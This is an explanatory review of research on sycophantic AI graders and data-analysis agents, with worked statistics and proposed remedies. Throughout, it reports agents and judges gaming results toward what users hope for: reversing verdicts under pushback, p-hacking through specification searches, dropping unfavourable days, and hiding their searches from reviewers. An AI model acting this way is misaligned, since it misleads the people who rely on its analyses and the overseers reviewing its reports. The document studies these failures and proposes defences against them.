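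The models differed widely, and their consistency when a question was repeated did not reliably predict how they would behave under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent of the nine under trivial changes, altering 2% of its verdicts, but it altered 44% under sustained pressure. After a single scripted challenge, Gemini 3.1 Pro altered only 7% and GPT-5 altered 32%, so deference isn't inevitable in LLM judges.

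Testing with one kind of challenge isn't enough. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 trials on 11 leading models and found that the models that yielded most to a flat contradiction were not generally the ones that yielded most to an expression of doubt. Some changed answers were real corrections, made when a model worked through the problem again, but another model dropped correct answers without showing any work.

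### How arguing changes a pass rate

People dispute failures and keep quiet about passes. A deferential grader therefore becomes a lenient one, but only for those who argue.

Suppose a grader fails every bad report and 5% of good ones. Analyst A submits 100 reports, of which 60 are good, and 57 pass at first. A disputes all 43 failures. If the grader reverses itself at the rates from Dutta and Moharir's first test, it reinstates about 2 of the 3 good reports and also passes 18 of the 40 bad ones. A's pass rate rises to 77%. Analyst B, whose reports are good 70% of the time, accepts the verdicts and has a pass rate of about 67%.

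The better analyst now ranks lower, for the same reason that system B did. The grader's specificity is 0.55 for A and 1 for B. This difference reflects persistence rather than the quality of the reports. Correcting for it would require separate error rates for each person, and those rates could change whenever someone learned to complain more effectively.

AI reviewers of research papers may already defer to authors in this way. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had three kinds of AI reviewer recommend whether to accept 1,963 conference submissions, with and without a reply from an AI playing the author. The reply could promise revisions but couldn't supply new results. It lowered the reviewers' F1 score, a measure of how well their recommendations matched the real decisions, by 5 to 10 points in all six comparisons. Deference would explain the drop, but so would the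 reply distracting reviewers from the paper.

Refusing all appeals would leave no way to correct the grader when it fails a good report. Kim and Khashabi suggest putting the objection to the model as a comparison in a new session. This removes the pressure of a conversation but not the risk of error, since their side-by-side judges still abandoned 31% of right answers. A new session also avoids the drift that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, where models that marked 180 student submissions in one continuous conversation moved away from expert scores. If the grader also records its first verdict next to the final one, a manager comparing A with B can at least see that 20 of A's 77 passes came from arguing.

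## Data analysis when pleasing the analyst is part of the objective

An analyst can usually defend several ways of analysing the same data, and these give somewhat different results. An evaluator that rewards agreement can therefore favour the result the analyst wants without accepting any faulty calculations, by preferring a sound analysis that produced it. Trying many defensible analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired result is called specification search, or p-hacking.

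Suppose an evaluator scores each report as

score = quality + w × support

where support is how strongly the report backs the user's hypothesis, and the weight w sets the size of the agreement bonus. An AI agent trained on this score can raise it by analysing the data better or by finding an analysis that the user will like.

### What the bonus does to each aim of an analysis

The harm depends on what the analysis is for. If the aim is to estimate a quantity, the bonus adds a fixed bias. Let x be the sales lift that the data show and d the lift that the report gives, both in percentage points. If quality is -(d - x)² and support is d, the score is highest at

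d = x + w/2

With w at 1, the best-scoring report overstates a lift of 1.2% as 1.7%. More data reduces the random error but doesn't remove the extra half point. If the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 1 point, a 95% interval around the shifted estimate contains the true lift about 92% of the time. With 100 times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.1 points, and the interval contains the true lift only about once in a thousand times.

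A hypothesis test is supposed to have a known error rate. The usual test declares an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When there is no effect, it gives a false alarm in the direction the analyst hopes for 2.5% of the time. A bonus for pleasing the analyst worth one standard error lowers the threshold in that direction to 0.96 and raises the false alarm rate to 17%. If the analyst hopes to find no effect, the same bonus raises the threshold to 2.96. A real effect that the test would normally detect 80% of the time then goes undetected more than half the time.

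Exploratory analysis can tolerate a lot of searching because its purpose is to find ideas to test later on new data. A bonus for pleasing the analyst harms it because the evaluator then ranks surprises last. If sales rose only in the shops that didn't run the advertisements, an analyst who believes in the campaign needs to see that pattern, but the evaluator would rank it low.

Prediction is easier to protect from the incentive to please the analyst, because a forecast can be checked against next month's sales. If the analyst's hunches are informative, the forecaster can use them as an input and learn from past forecasts how much weight to give them. Rewarding the forecaster for agreeing with the hunches can't make its forecasts more accurate than that. But this protection disappears if the analyst also chooses which months to check.

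When the user has a decision to make, the bonus can make them worse off by their own standards. Suppose repeating the campaign would earn $100,000 if it works and lose $100,000 if it doesn't, so it is worth doing only if the chance of success is above 50%. If the chance is 30% based on the evidence, the expected result is a loss of $40,000. An evaluator that reports 66% because the analyst is hopeful would lead the company to repeat the campaign.

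### Choosing among analyses of pure noise

Suppose instead that the campaign did nothing, and that an agent runs 20 independent analyses of the sales data. Each has a 5% chance of being significant, meaning far enough from zero to pass the usual test. The chance that at least one of them passes is

1 - 0.95^20 = 64%

Half of these false alarms would suggest that the campaign reduced sales. The chance of at least one significant increase is 1 - 0.975^20, or about 40%.

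The search also inflates the estimate. When there is no effect, each estimate divided by its standard error follows the standard normal distribution, with density φ and cumulative probability Φ. The largest of k estimates is below z only if all k of them are, which has probability Φ(z)^k. The average of the largest is therefore

∫ z × k × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(k-1) dz

over all values of z. For 20 analyses this is 1.87. In the sales example the standard error is about one percentage point, so the best of 20 analyses would show, on average, a lift of about 1.9% from a campaign that had no effect.

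| Independent analyses | Chance of any significant result | Chance of a significant increase | Average largest estimate (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 1.16 |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 2.51 |

Making the bonus small doesn't necessarily help. If all 20 analyses are equally good, any positive w selects the largest estimate, because nothing else separates the scores. If quality does vary, following a normal distribution with standard deviation s and unrelated to the estimates, then the selected estimate averages

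1.87 × w / √(s² + w²)

standard errors above zero, with support measured in standard errors. Even when s is three times w, the winning report overstates the effect by about 0.6 standard errors.

Real analyses give smaller figures because they aren't independent. They use mostly the same customers and weeks, so adding a control variable or dropping one shop changes the estimate only a little. If every pair of estimates has correlation r, they all share part of their random error, and picking the largest estimate doesn't increase that part. The average largest of 20 estimates falls to 1.87 × √(1 - r) standard errors. At a correlation of 0.8, that is about 0.8 standard errors, and the chance of at least one significant result falls from 64% to about 22%.

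The documentation for *p-hacking-skills*, an open-source tool for studying specification searches, reports how often 12 common strategies produce a significant result in simulations where the true effect is zero. Trying different control variables does so 6.8% of the time, excluding outliers 12.6%, analysing subgroups 21.4% and transforming variables 25%. Applying all the strategies in sequence raises the rate to only 51%, because they increasingly produce the same false results.

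A search that adapts to its results is more effective than these figures suggest. In another of the tool's simulations, the search changed one choice at a time, kept any change that made the result more significant, and stopped once it reached significance. After about 25 analyses, it had succeeded on 64% of datasets with no real effect. Training an agent on a score with an agreement bonus would reward this kind of search.

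### Where the user's wishes belong

Users should decide what question the analysis answers. If they care about new customers in the north, a report about all customers is worse, even if its findings are more favourable. They should also choose the metric, since only the company can say whether it wants sales, profit or repeat visits. An evaluator can count following both choices as part of quality without rewarding the analysis for reaching the answer users hoped for.

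The user should also set the costs of being wrong. In the earlier decision, a company that would lose only $20,000 if the campaign failed should go ahead at a 30% chance of success, because its expected gain is $16,000. The size of the potential loss affects the decision but not the chance of success. In a hypothesis test, the same costs determine how many false alarms to accept and how much data to collect.

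A request is harder to judge when the analyst makes it after seeing the results. For example, an analyst might ask to exclude a day on which a fire closed the warehouse. This is reasonable if the analyst would also have excluded the day had sales been unusually high. People may not know how they would have reacted, so researchers write down their exclusions and metrics before they see the outcome. Someone who discovers a better metric halfway through can still use it, but needs new data to test a hypothesis with it.

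### What coding agents do when someone wants a result

Coding agents, which write and run analysis code, make specification searches much easier. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, in 640 sessions on data from four published papers that had found no effect. According to the summary in *p-hacking-skills*, both agents refused when explicitly asked for significant results, and called the request misconduct. But both complied when asked to produce an "upper-bound" estimate by exploring other approaches and reporting the most significant one, and they wrote code that looped through the possible analyses and ranked them by significance.

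The second request can be legitimate. A researcher may want to know how large an effect the data could support. An agent can answer honestly by reporting the largest estimate, how many analyses it tried, and that the usual p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) no longer applies. An evaluator that rewards agents for refusing suspiciously worded requests would penalise that answer and still miss a search for the largest estimate that someone requested politely. It would do better to check whether the report discloses the search.

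Pressure towards a particular result can improve accuracy when that result is correct. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce published results, with and without instructions that favoured analyses close to the original. With those instructions, overall accuracy on individual tasks rose from 93.4% to 94.1% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex. But accuracy fell on tasks that were impossible because the data or code were missing, where the right response was to say so. It dropped from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. If an evaluator were tested only on reproducible findings, the pressure would look helpful.

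Agents may also search for a finding when nobody has a particular answer in mind. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 97 of 99 datasets. The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5.

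The data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. Even if all 18 measures were independent, picking the best would give a significant result only about 60% of the time, so Luna must often have varied something else, such as the subgroup or the control variables. The individual analyses were sound. When the researchers ran agents' programs on new datasets with no effect, the programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

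This request was for exploration, and the prompt asked agents to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, so a false lead would do limited harm if the next study used new data. The search also usually found real effects when there were any. In a version where the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points and improved three related outcomes, Luna chose an outcome with a true effect on 87 of 99 datasets. On the other 12, it chose an outcome with no true effect, which the next study would then have investigated.

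In a further test, Gunsilius and colleagues wrote to Luna as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to lead a policy brief with the most compelling finding. Luna tried six measures of support for welfare and chose the one with the clearest result, which linked more immigration to less support for helping the unemployed. The think tank probably would not have welcomed this finding. On the full data, 13 of 20 reruns led with this analysis, as did 11 of 20 runs with an anti-immigration version of the request. Luna seems to have selected more for a strong result than for a politically convenient one. However, all six of its estimates pointed the same way, so it would have had to search further to find a result that suited the think tank.

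Newer models may be less responsive to a user's stated politics. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an anti-immigration persona, it found that immigration significantly reduced support for welfare in 13 of 18 runs. With a pro-immigration persona, it found a significant increase in 9 of 19. Sonnet 5.5 and Luna never reported a significant result that matched the persona. Both models would pass a persona-based test for sycophancy, even though both often found significant effects in data that contained none.

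### Estimates that hold while verdicts move

An analysis can also be sound throughout and still end in an unsupported conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human research teams had already analysed. They then repeated the test with a prompt telling the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

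| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | Runs that concluded it was supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, confirmatory | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The small changes in the first column could be due to chance, but Claude Code's verdicts reversed almost completely. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias is in interpretation, not estimation. But the first column averages over every estimate an agent ran, so it would not change if the agent searched through specifications and then emphasised the favourable results. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, of which 18.7% were favourable, so it already had about ten that it could emphasise to satisfy the confirmatory prompt.

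The researchers attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code specified in advance what would count as support in 11 of its 20 plans, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. It did so in only 8 plans under the confirmatory prompt. Of the 12 confirmatory plans without a rule, at least 10 led to a finding of support.

This explanation seems incomplete. Since 18 runs ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also ended in support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended in support. A rule that the agent writes for itself offers little protection if the agent can write a lax one or ignore it at the end. One run saw that 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the right direction, then adopted a rule based on that count. Someone other than the agent needs to set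 the rule and check that the conclusion follows it.

Merely stating a belief had much less effect. When the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the average estimates barely changed. Verdicts that the data supported this belief rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 of 20 for Codex, which could easily be chance.

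In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) found that models' estimates did change with the user's stated goal. They simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, some of which had merged, so they knew the true effect. The mergers eventually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others, for an average of about 4.2%. Fourteen models analysed the data under three prompts, which said that the user wanted to determine whether mergers raise prices, to show that they do, or to show that they don't.

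Allen and Peterson measured skill, which they call intelligence, by how close a model's estimates for each department came to the truth under the neutral prompt. They measured resistance to pressure, which they call integrity, by how little the estimates fell when the user wanted to show no increase:

compliance = (neutral estimate - estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

They averaged this over the six departments. A model that reports 4% under the neutral prompt and 1% under pressure has a compliance of 75%.

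The most accurate models generally shifted their results the most toward what the user hoped to find. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user hoped for none. The same pattern appeared when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue. A company that chose its analysis model by accuracy on neutral questions could therefore end up with one especially responsive to what its managers hope to find.

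The trade-off may be weaker than it looks. A model that can't analyse the data well might give similar wrong answers whatever the user wanted, and would count as having integrity. Some models may also have read "I want to show" as a request to make the best case for one side, as a lawyer would. That is reasonable if disclosed in the report, but a reader who sees only the estimate would be misled. With 14 models, all now superseded, the study can't establish that greater skill causes greater compliance.

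The two experiments had different results on whether the prompt changes the estimates, perhaps because they measured different things. Allen and Peterson recorded the effect reported in each response, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues included every estimate the agent produced. If an agent runs the same analyses under both prompts but reports a different one under each, the reported effect changes while the average over all the analyses doesn't. The models and prompts also differed, so this is only a possible explanation.

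### An agent that suggested dropping bad days

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour in a working product, an agent that Meta built to help staff with A/B tests of its products. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing the readings from unfavourable days.

Dropping a few bad days can change a result more than people may expect. Suppose a test runs for 14 days with equal random variation each day. Dropping the worst day raises the estimate by about half a standard error on average, and dropping the worst three raises it by about 1.3 standard errors. In the sales example, dropping three days would turn an inconclusive lift of 1.2% into one of about 2.5%.

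Some users explicitly asked the agent to search for a significant result. One asked whether any seven-day period had one. Checking each of the four separate weeks in a four-week test gives a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Searching all 22 overlapping seven-day periods raises that chance further, though it stays below the 68% that 22 independent periods would give. Another user named a date whose removal would make the result significant and asked the agent to look for a valid reason to remove it. There may have been one, but an agent that starts from the desired result and looks for reasons to support it will often find something.

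The agent did this despite a design that prevents many other errors. The language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, but ordinary code computes every number in a report's tables and figures. The command-line tools reject dates outside the experiment, and a report can't go out until every required section is filled and every table and figure traces back to the tool that produced it. These controls stop the model from inventing or miscopying numbers, but it can still choose favourable days because the code will correctly compute the lift for whichever days it receives.

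Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions added after the results were known, and tests extended after someone had looked at the results. Staff may still search freely when debugging, but a decision to launch a product is supposed to rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration fixed before the test. Daley and colleagues don't report how often the agent suggested these practices or how many false results reached a decision. They attribute the behaviour to sycophancy but don't describe an evaluator that rewarded it.

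### Labels that lean towards the hypothesis

Researchers also use language models to produce the data, by labelling thousands of texts that people would take weeks to read. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the campaign made customers happier. A model labels comments from customers who saw the advertisements and customers who didn't, and ordinary code compares the share of happy comments in each group.

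Labelling errors do different kinds of damage depending on whether they favour one group. If the model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, a true difference looks smaller than it is, just as a lenient judge shrinks the gap between two systems. If it gives the benefit of the doubt only to customers who saw the advertisements, it can create a difference from nothing. When the true share of happy comments is π in both groups, the false difference is

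π × (sensitivity with ads - sensitivity without) + (1 - π) × (specificity without ads - specificity with)

where happy comments take the place of good outputs, and unhappy ones the place of bad outputs.

| Group | Truly happy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Labelled happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't see the ads | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Saw the ads | 50% | 94% | 86% | 90% | 54% |

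In this invented example, the model is 90% accurate in both groups, yet the campaign appears to have raised happiness by 4 percentage points. A developer who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong. With 2,000 comments per group, the false effect is about 2.5 standard errors from zero and would usually be statistically significant. Increasing the sample to 10,000 per group raises this to 5.7 standard errors, which makes a significant result almost certain.

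A model could acquire such a lean in training, if an evaluator rewarded labels that suited the researcher, or from a prompt that states the hypothesis. Botas and colleagues found that models moved much further towards a user's belief when given a task that assumed the belief was true. They tested written responses, so the size of the effect on labels is unknown. But even a small lean matters, because the example needed the labels to shift by only 4 points in each direction.

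Researchers can also create the bias themselves by rewording the labelling prompt until the labels give the desired result. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, compare this practice to p-hacking and argue against trusting language models as impartial data analysts. Each new wording is another analysis of the same comments, so trying more wordings raises the chance of getting the desired result by luck, as in any specification search. Readers can easily miss the search, because a paper may describe its final prompt in full without mentioning the earlier ones.

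Keeping the hypothesis and the customer's group out of the prompt removes the most obvious cues, although a comment that mentions the advertisements will still reveal the group. The analyst can check for remaining bias by having people label a random sample of comments from each group without knowing which group each comment came from. The sample has to be large enough to estimate the model's errors for each group. With 200 comments per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 6 points, too wide to rule out the 4-point bias in the example.

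## Whether AI reviewers catch analyses bent toward a wanted answer

In tests by two research teams, reviewers found real errors but let through many analyses that leaned towards the answer the analyst wanted or expected. Both teams tested roughly the arrangement that someone could use to defend an agreeable AI analyst. This defence accepts that the analyst leans towards the hoped-for result, but relies on a strict reviewer to check each report before anyone uses it.

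### A reviewer with the full transcript

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents carry out 4,946 complete analyses. Each agent tested one of three hypotheses on a matching dataset: that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, or that people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate so that agents would disagree about methods, not about the question.

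Four models each worked under five personas. One was neutral, one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was convinced that it was true. The other two sought confirmation. Under the milder one, the agent had to search exhaustively for the most favourable defensible analysis and describe the search openly. Under the stronger one, it had to leave the search out of its report and maximise the evidence for the hypothesis, with the added instruction "I DONT CARE HOW".

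The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had more information than most reviewers. It read the whole transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results, and scored the analysis on criteria such as whether the conclusion followed from the estimate and its uncertainty.

| Persona | Runs rejected |
|---|---|
| Sceptical | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Convinced | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | 53% |
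| Strongly confirmation-seeking | 57% |

The auditor's comments mentioned specification search and overclaiming far more often for the confirmation-seeking personas, but it still passed almost half of those runs. Its rejection rate also varied by model. Under the strongest persona, it rejected 84% of the runs by Qwen3 Coder but only 32% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5, close to the 29% it rejected when Haiku ran with a neutral persona. Haiku may not have followed the instruction, or it may have searched in a way that looked more legitimate.

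Rejecting these runs narrowed the differences between personas, but the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis still differed between the sceptical persona and the strongly confirmation-seeking one by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data. The sceptical and convinced personas differed only modestly, so asking for a result had a much larger effect than stating a belief.

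Some of the approvals are defensible. A report that openly presents the strongest case for a hypothesis isn't dishonest, and the milder persona asked for that. But the stronger persona asked for concealment, and the auditor rejected its runs only 4 percentage points more often.

Rejection is also a weak deterrent when running another analysis takes almost no time or money. If each attempt has an independent 57% chance of being rejected by the auditor, an analyst needs 2.3 attempts on average to get one approved, and has a 94% chance of at least one approval in five attempts.

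### Agents with a belief and no request

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent a short statement of belief instead of asking for a particular result. One statement, for example, was that immigration erodes support for the welfare state, and another was that it may strengthen it. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. The four questions concerned immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, 20 agents were given one belief and 20 an opposing one. Each agent fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, with all its earlier results in view, and then chose one of the hundred models as its finding.

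The agents' findings differed in line with their beliefs. The immigration agents estimated how support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. On average, pro-immigration agents gave estimates 2.0 percentage points higher than anti-immigration agents did. Among 42 human teams who had analysed the same survey, the gap between the two camps was 2.8 points. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, removing any real link with welfare attitudes, the agents still produced a gap of 0.8 points.

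Besides stating a belief, the prompts told agents to approach the analysis from that perspective and to recall it before every round, which is stronger pressure than a passing remark from a user. The effect also seems to be fading, since the newer models that Gunsilius and colleagues gave these personas never reported a significant result that matched their persona. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether reviewers would notice the bias in an agent that had it than of how current agents behave.

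An AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, mostly failed to catch these analyses, passing 137 of the 160 reports (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics then rated 40 of the analyses, with three raters for each, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs, so it didn't appear to favour one side.

These verdicts are a doubtful measure of quality. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. If it passed those 40 at its usual rate of 86%, passing the same share at random would also have produced about 70% agreement. The human reviewers also disagreed with one another fairly often. The 86% pass rate therefore doesn't establish that 86% of the analyses were sound, but it does show that biased analyses can pass this kind of review.

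### How the bias entered

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results on average. Their averages diverged over the next nine rounds, as each agent looked at its results and decided what to try next. Miao and colleagues call this stage exploration.

A simple regression suggested that more immigration goes with less support for welfare. In its notes, an anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent finding. A pro-immigration agent with an essentially identical result wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to compare each country with itself over time. This is a good objection that a careful statistician might well raise, but raising it only when the result is unwelcome biases the analysis.

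The same thing happened with the choice of measure. Analyses based on the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative results, and those based on recent arrivals positive ones. The odds of using recent arrivals were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Either measure is reasonable, so a reviewer could not point to a mistake in any single analysis.

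Bias entered again when each agent picked which finding to report. On all four questions, the chosen analyses matched the agents' beliefs more closely than the average analysis from the last round did. An agent looking for a sales lift could introduce bias both during its analysis and when choosing what to report. It might question the control group after seeing a lift of 0.4%, accept it after seeing 1.8%, and then report the 2.5% it got by leaving out three days.

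### Why stricter review does not solve this

Two agents could submit identical reports on the advertising campaign even if one planned its analysis in advance and ran it once, while the other ran a hundred analyses and reported the most favourable. A reviewer who sees only the reports must give both the same verdict. Raising the standard can't separate them, because the difference lies in how the agents arrived at the analysis.

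The reviewers in the immigration study saw a summary of the final analysis, covering its outcome, sample, controls and model, much as a journal's readers would. Under their instructions, choosing a different reasonable method was not an error. This rule may keep reviewers from rejecting anything that departs from their own habits, but it also leaves them no grounds for objecting when an analyst chooses between two good measures to get a wanted answer.

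An analysis bent toward a wanted answer is harder to spot when the analyst is more skilled. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna agents look for the most statistically compelling finding in data on minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants. An AI reviewer judged 98.5% of their analyses methodologically sound. Yet the agents chose each of the main measures of employment at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it didn't.

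Giving reviewers the transcript helps, as the rejection rates in the first study suggest. But a transcript only records what the agent did with the data it had, and the false alarm rate also depends on what the agent would have done if the results had been different. For example, an agent might run one analysis, find a significant lift and stop. Its transcript would look exemplary even if the agent would have tried twenty more analyses after a disappointing result.

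A reviewer could instead ask the agent how many analyses it ran and apply a standard correction for multiple tests. In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But on random subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, so the correction depended heavily on how much each run happened to search. In simulations with no real effects, agents often mentioned corrected p-values in their reports but never gave one as the p-value of their main finding.

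Reviewers' comments may not change analyses much either. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about stock trading and then revise their work after written AI reviews. The spread of their estimates hardly changed. It shrank sharply only after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, mostly because they imitated those reports.

### Comparing a result with the analyses nobody reported

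One proposed remedy is to ask how unusual a result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. Miao and colleagues measure this with the m-value, short for multiverse value. If T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones, and t is the reported result, then

m = 2 × min(P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t))

An ordinary p-value measures how often chance would produce a result this extreme if the same analysis were run on new data. The m-value is calculated by varying the analysis of the same data instead.

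To estimate it, the researchers use a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs and a neutral one.
2. Several agents work under each persona, and the system logs every analysis they try, including those they discard.
3. A reviewer removes analyses with serious errors.
4. The researcher counts how many of the remaining results are at least as extreme as the reported one, and doubles the smaller tail.

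Suppose this produces 1,000 acceptable analyses of the sales data, and only 20 show a lift of 2.5% or more. A report of 2.5% then has an m-value of 2 × 20/1,000, or 0.04. A manager who reads that figure knows that the analyst's result is near the extreme of what acceptable analyses produce.

For the immigration question, 60 agent runs produced about 6,000 analyses for roughly $100, and 4,392 survived review. The middle 95% of the surviving results ranged from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above, so analyses that passed review could support strong claims in either direction. Of 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same pool.

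That excess could mean that people selected extreme results or that the agents' pool was too narrow. Gao and Xiao found that their agents explored a smaller range of methods than human researchers do, and about a fifth of the human immigration analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. Rebuilding the pool with a different company's model led to the same conclusion for 93% of the low m-values. This rules out a problem specific to one model, but both models could miss the same methods.

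The m-value depends on the pool. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make a previously unusual anti-immigration result look ordinary, without any change to the report or the data. An extreme result also isn't necessarily wrong. If most analysts use a poor method, the one who uses the right method may well end up in the tail.

The m-value also often fails to detect searching for a wanted result. If an agent draws 20 independent analyses from the pool and reports the largest result, the m-value falls below 0.05 only about 40% of the time. Nor does it protect against luck in the data themselves. If sales happened to rise during a campaign that had no effect, most analyses will show a lift, so a report of one will look typical.

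### Replaying the agent on other data

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a different remedy, selective replay, which relies on an AI agent's ability to start again with no memory of what it found. The method estimates how much more likely the agent is to choose an analysis when that analysis looks good, and adjusts the p-value accordingly.

The procedure starts from the agent's reported p-value and the code that produced it. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data, runs the code on each, and sorts them into favourable ones, where the p-value is as low as the reported one or lower, and unfavourable ones. Fresh copies of the agent then receive the original prompt and a subsample from one group or the other, and the researcher records how often they choose the original analysis. If they do so at rate a on favourable subsamples and rate b on unfavourable ones, then

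corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 - p) × b)

The denominator is the overall rate at which the agent chooses the analysis when there is no real effect, because in that case a fraction p of datasets would look this favourable by chance.

Suppose the agent reports a sales lift with p = 0.03. It chooses the same analysis on 30% of favourable subsamples and 10% of unfavourable ones, so its overall rate is 0.03 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.10, or 10.6%. The rate on favourable subsamples is about 2.8 times the overall rate, and multiplying 0.03 by that ratio gives a corrected p-value of about 0.085. If both rates had been 30%, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03, however many other analyses the agent had tried.

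In the simulated job-support trials, Luna reported a significant effect on 97 of 99 datasets with no real effects, but the replay test accepted only 5.1% of the findings. The test doesn't always overturn a result. For the think-tank brief on immigration, Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The finding's m-value was an unremarkable 0.23 because agents with other personas often got similar results. The two methods can disagree because replay detects a choice of analysis that depends on the data, whether or not the result is unusual.

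That strength is also a limit, because replay corrects nothing when an agent makes the same choice on every subsample. An agent might, for example, always measure immigration by recent arrivals because it expects that measure to make immigration look good. The m-value has a better chance of exposing this fixed slant, provided that the pool includes agents without it.

Selective replay needs data that divide into independent units, such as customers or whole countries, so it doesn't yet cover time series. The agent has to choose analyses on small subsamples much as it would on the full data, and it has to report honestly which analysis it ran. It must also choose the original analysis in enough of the replays. In 19 of the 99 simulations it never did, and the method treats the finding as not significant in such cases. A single p-value takes hundreds of agent runs, and the test loses power.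 When the programme did raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance.

The most serious restriction for an agreeable analyst is that the prompt must not depend on the results. If the sales analyst reads a draft, says that it looks too pessimistic and asks for another, the sales analyst is making part of the selection, and a person can't be reset and run again.

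### Fixing the analysis in advance

Pre-specification, or writing down the analysis plan before seeing the outcome, avoids the need to estimate any of this. A wish for good news can still influence the plan, but no one can tailor the plan to results that don't exist yet. The drawback is that it limits flexibility, which is much of the reason for using an agent.

A detailed plan leaves even a large group of agents little room to differ. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had analysed the referee data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure.

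Preregistered plans are easy to fake when the data are already available, because an analyst can run twenty analyses and then register the best one. A researcher who uses a language model to label texts can do the same with prompts. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest using a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher settles the procedure on current models and registers it, along with rules for which future models qualify. The researcher then runs it on the first qualifying model to be released and reports the result.

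Thomas and colleagues tested whether a false effect produced with one model would also appear with another, using 20 models and 11 prompts and settings on two tasks with known answers. In the first task, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which people presumably wrote. In the second, models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, and the correct answer should have been the second day half the time. When a setup produced a false effect with one model, the effect failed to appear with the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. In a test they registered beforehand, it failed to appear in 6 of 7 cases.

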